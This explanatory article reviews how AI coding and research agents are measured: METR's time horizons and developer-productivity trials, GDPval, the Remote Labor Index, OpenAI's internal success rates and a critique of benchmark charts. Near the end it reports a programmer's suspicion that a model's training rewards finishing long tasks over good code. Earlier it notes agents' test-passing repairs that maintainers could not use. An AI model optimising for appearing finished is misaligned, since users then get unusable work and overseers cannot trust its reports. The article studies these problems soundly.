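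METR doesn't conclude that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually get comments from the maintainer and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

A smaller study, METR (2025), estimated how much work such repairs still need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its attempts and found that maintainers could not have used any of them as is. The four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, mostly on missing tests and documentation. The original maintainers had taken about 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's code could still have saved time, but much less than if the passing code had been ready to use.

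Correct solutions can also fail tests because, as OpenAI points out, programmers often write tests to check one specific change. This was rare in METR's sample, where the maintainers looked at 27 bugs whose repairs had failed the tests and found a valid repair for only one of them.

### Unwritten context and checkable tasks

Every regular contributor to a project often knows conventions that nobody has written down. METR's tasks require little of this knowledge, so METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work. The shop's owner may know that the school next door closes in August, but an agent that knows only last month's sales will order too much.

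Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a program can grade. Caban cites a review of 84 papers on evaluating AI agents, in which 83% measured technical performance and only 30% included an evaluation centred on people. This preference for gradable tasks probably makes scores too high as well as too narrow. METR explains in its note on the limits of time horizons that developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on any task that a program can grade. To avoid overestimating what models can do elsewhere, a benchmark designer would have to build tasks more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which is hard.

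Kapoor led the comparison of nine models in standard harnesses. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed METR's recent addition of tasks that need judgment and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

### Did AI make programmers faster?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI tools helped experienced programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had made them faster.

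At about the same time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of around an hour, and many of the developers' tasks took about that long. The review of its repairs suggests that the tools could still slow people down partly because checking and finishing the code took much of the time that writing it would have taken. These developers also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from the tools than a newcomer would.

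The trial is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a larger one in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and Bowley warns against quoting the 18% as a finding because METR considers the data unreliable.

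The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours either way and one of these longer tasks. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the longer task, the measured saving is zero.

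METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before. It also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people away, and had trouble timing developers who worked on something else while their agents ran.

Other methods give larger numbers but have the opposite weakness. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13. The author called this a soft upper bound and thought the true productivity gain was substantially lower. One likely reason is that people use agents for tasks they would not have done by hand. If an agent takes one minute to make a chart that would have taken an hour, it saves the user that time only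 if they would otherwise have made the chart themselves.

Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion. The assumption about quality looks doubtful because maintainers often rejected agents' code for being poorly written, although that code came from older models.

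### What users add without noticing

An agent can look more capable in everyday use than on a benchmark because the user does part of the work. The user mentions a forgotten detail, points out an error or tells the agent to try another file, and later remembers only that the agent finished the job.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measured how often this happens among the company's own researchers. It used a model to read records of their work with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

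Suppose an agent finishes 35 out of 100 tasks by itself and another 35 after someone steps in. A researcher using the agent sees 70 finished tasks, while a benchmark that doesn't allow help would report 35%. Both figures are correct. The higher one helps the researcher decide whether the agent is worth using, and someone who plans to leave an agent alone with a shop needs the lower one. But the lower figure can understate what the agent could have done alone, because some interventions weren't necessary. For example, the researcher may have changed their mind about what they wanted.

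Memory can add to the effect. If an agent succeeds at 10 out of 20 tasks, but its owner later remembers nine of the successes and only five of the failures, the agent seems to succeed 64% of the time. METR's first trial shows that even experienced professionals can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. For a better estimate, the owner could choose 20 typical tasks in advance, then record each result and all the help the agent got.

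### How everyday use hides ability

Many people have formed their opinion of AI by giving one-line requests to a free model without tools, so they haven't tested what the best agents can do.

The wording of an instruction alone makes a large difference to how well agents perform. In PersonaCUABench, agents completed far less of their web tasks when a simulated user rewrote the instructions in the voice of an ordinary person. The user's dialect may matter too. Caban cites a study of τ-bench's shopping tasks in which agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English. Two customers could therefore get different results from the same agent and disagree about how good it is.

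Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its private reasoning. Someone who pastes questions into a chat window may give a model even less memory and fewer tools than the standard setup.

Budgets differ even more. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). More spending doesn't guarantee better work, but it can let several agents try different approaches and check each other's work, which isn't possible for someone who uses a dollar's worth a day.

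Experience also goes out of date quickly. Someone who last tried an agent a year ago may remember it accurately, but at the recent growth rate of time horizons, that agent had about a tenth of the current horizon.

### Two tests of paid work

Two benchmarks from 2025 tested work that people do for money, to get closer to everyday use, and their results were very different. In OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, models did tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience designed the tasks, and experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of the comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%.

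The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, used 240 complete freelance projects, including product animations, architectural drawings and video games. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects.

These scores are too old to show what the agents of late 2026 can do. The gap between them probably comes partly from the length of the work. Suppose a freelance project has ten parts, an agent does each part acceptably 70% of the time, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is bad. If success on each part is independent of the others, the client accepts about 2.8% of such projects (0.7^10). The same agent could therefore do well on GDPval and badly on the Remote Labor Index.

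The type of work differs too. A GDPval task comes with a complete brief and usually asks for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, which language models handle well. Many of the freelance projects asked for video, sound or a 3D model. To check an animation, an agent has to open it in the right program, watch it and notice errors such as a misplaced shadow. Some agents submitted files that wouldn't open or videos that stopped far too early.

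"Economically valuable work" therefore covers jobs that can be very easy or very hard for the same agent. To measure how much of the gap comes from length, researchers could split the freelance projects into parts, write a complete brief for each part, and have experts grade the parts separately. If agents still failed most of the parts, the projects' media would explain the gap better than their length.

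GDPval shares a limitation with SWE-bench Verified. An expert may prefer one document over another even if an employer couldn't use either without changes. METR suspects that its findings about rejected repairs also apply to a variant of GDPval.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI

A company that uses its own agents all day can measure them on real work. A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the company's figures on 18 November. A "jagged frontier" means that models are very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others that seem no harder. EconoTimes gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents finished without human help:

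| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered at least as much as its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as a 75% failure rate. That goes too far, because the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

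OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise from March to October doesn't measure the change in ability alone. The effect could be large. Suppose that in March agents can do 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and researchers give them only easy ones. By October, agents can do 80% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, but researchers now give them equal numbers of each. The overall success rate falls from 60% to 55%, although the agents have improved at both.

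### Are benchmark estimates 33 times too high?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that figures like these contradict METR's chart. He found that benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal results and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He concluded that forecasts based on such benchmarks badly overestimate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

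He reconstructed the horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, instead of using horizons METR had measured for the same models. In another comparison, he gives a reconstructed horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

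Drawing METR's type of curve through OpenAI's two October figures also gives a result similar to twelve minutes, although that seems very short for agents that finish almost half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. This calculation represents each range of task lengths by its midpoint on a doubling scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | 50% success | 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's research tasks, March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
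| OpenAI's research tasks, October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| METR's tasks, best public models in November | 27 hours | about 5 hours |

The last figure uses METR's finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. By this calculation, the benchmark horizon is about 20 times as long as the internal one at 80% success and 12 times as long at 50%. So Naam is right that the gap is large, and his figure of 33 is not absurd, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the success rate he chose.

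The 80% figure is also the least certain, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If agents had finished 32% of the longest tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, and the gap would shrink from about 20 times to 12, while the 50% horizon would hardly move. For the same reason, Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly is weak evidence of slow progress. Between March and October, the 50% horizon in the table grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast.

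His ratio of 133 is much less convincing than his ratio of 33, because it requires an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's November measurement for public models was up to 27 hours, but at only 50% success.

### Why the two horizons differ

Some of the remaining gap may exist because METR and OpenAI base their times on different people. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers. On METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would need, a task it counts as 2.2 hours could take a newcomer 11 to 40 hours. METR's 27 hours falls within that range, so this difference alone could explain the whole gap at 50% success. It probably explains only part of it, because a newcomer's disadvantage should shrink on longer work.

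Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap at 80%. Real requests sometimes depend on a file that no longer exists or an idea that could never work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its set, but a company's records contain many of them. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on possible tasks and the slope used earlier can do that only on tasks of about 1.1 hours or less, compared with 5.4 hours when every task is possible. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. METR's note on the limits of horizons similarly points out that if faulty tasks prevent anyone from scoring above 98% on a benchmark, every model will have a 99% horizon of zero.

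Naam lists impossible tasks among his critics' objections. The critics also suggested that the ECI may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he examined. The last objection is hard to check. METR assessed Anthropic in November and found that AI might be doubling its rate of progress, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from the published report.

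METR partly agrees with Naam, and had warned before his essay that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. It also expects an agent that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention may take a person longer. Naam credits METR with understanding the gap between its tasks and real work, and with trying to narrow it, but he still calls the charts wrong and badly misleading.

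The most direct test would be to take a random sample of OpenAI's research tasks, have people remove the impossible ones, have METR's contractors do the rest, and plot the agents' results against the contractors' times. If the horizon were still only a few hours, the most likely reasons would be unwritten context and messy work.

### A 35-hour coding run

In *Astra for Coding* (2026), Armin Ronacher, an experienced programmer, describes asking GPT-6 Astra to build a version of the Python programming language with a different way of running tasks side by side and different rules for variables. He let the model organise the work, keep its own notes and start other agents, and he didn't supervise it. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, he wrote, it had delivered "absolutely nothing of value".

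This case proves that an agent can stay busy for 35 hours without producing anything its user wants, so the length of a run doesn't measure success, but a single case can't show how often that happens. If the job would take a skilled person a month, the example curve for a model with a 27-hour horizon gives the agent a 17% chance of success. Even if the curve is right, then, the agent should fail about five times out of six. The failure therefore makes it only about 1.2 times as likely as before that the model can never do such work.

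Readers are also more likely to come across Ronacher's account than an account of an ordinary weekend of programming. People tend to write about an agent that built a whole game or wasted billions of tokens more often than about one that fixed a small bug. Collecting more such posts wouldn't remove this bias.

The code Ronacher kept is more informative than the result. It shows that agents used dense scripts to find and replace text in parts of the Python source, even though they had an editing tool. He says he has since seen the same habits in his normal work with the model, so leaving it unsupervised probably wasn't the only cause. He suspects that its training strongly rewards finishing long tasks and hardly penalises bad code. He can't see how OpenAI trained it, but his explanation fits the maintainers' complaints about code that passed its tests.

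He also found the model extremely good at other things, such as using a computer and figuring out how his robot vacuum cleaner works. To learn whether the lack of supervision caused the failure, he could start the same project several times and review the code every few hours in half of the runs. But at 4 billion tokens a run, few individual programmers could afford this.
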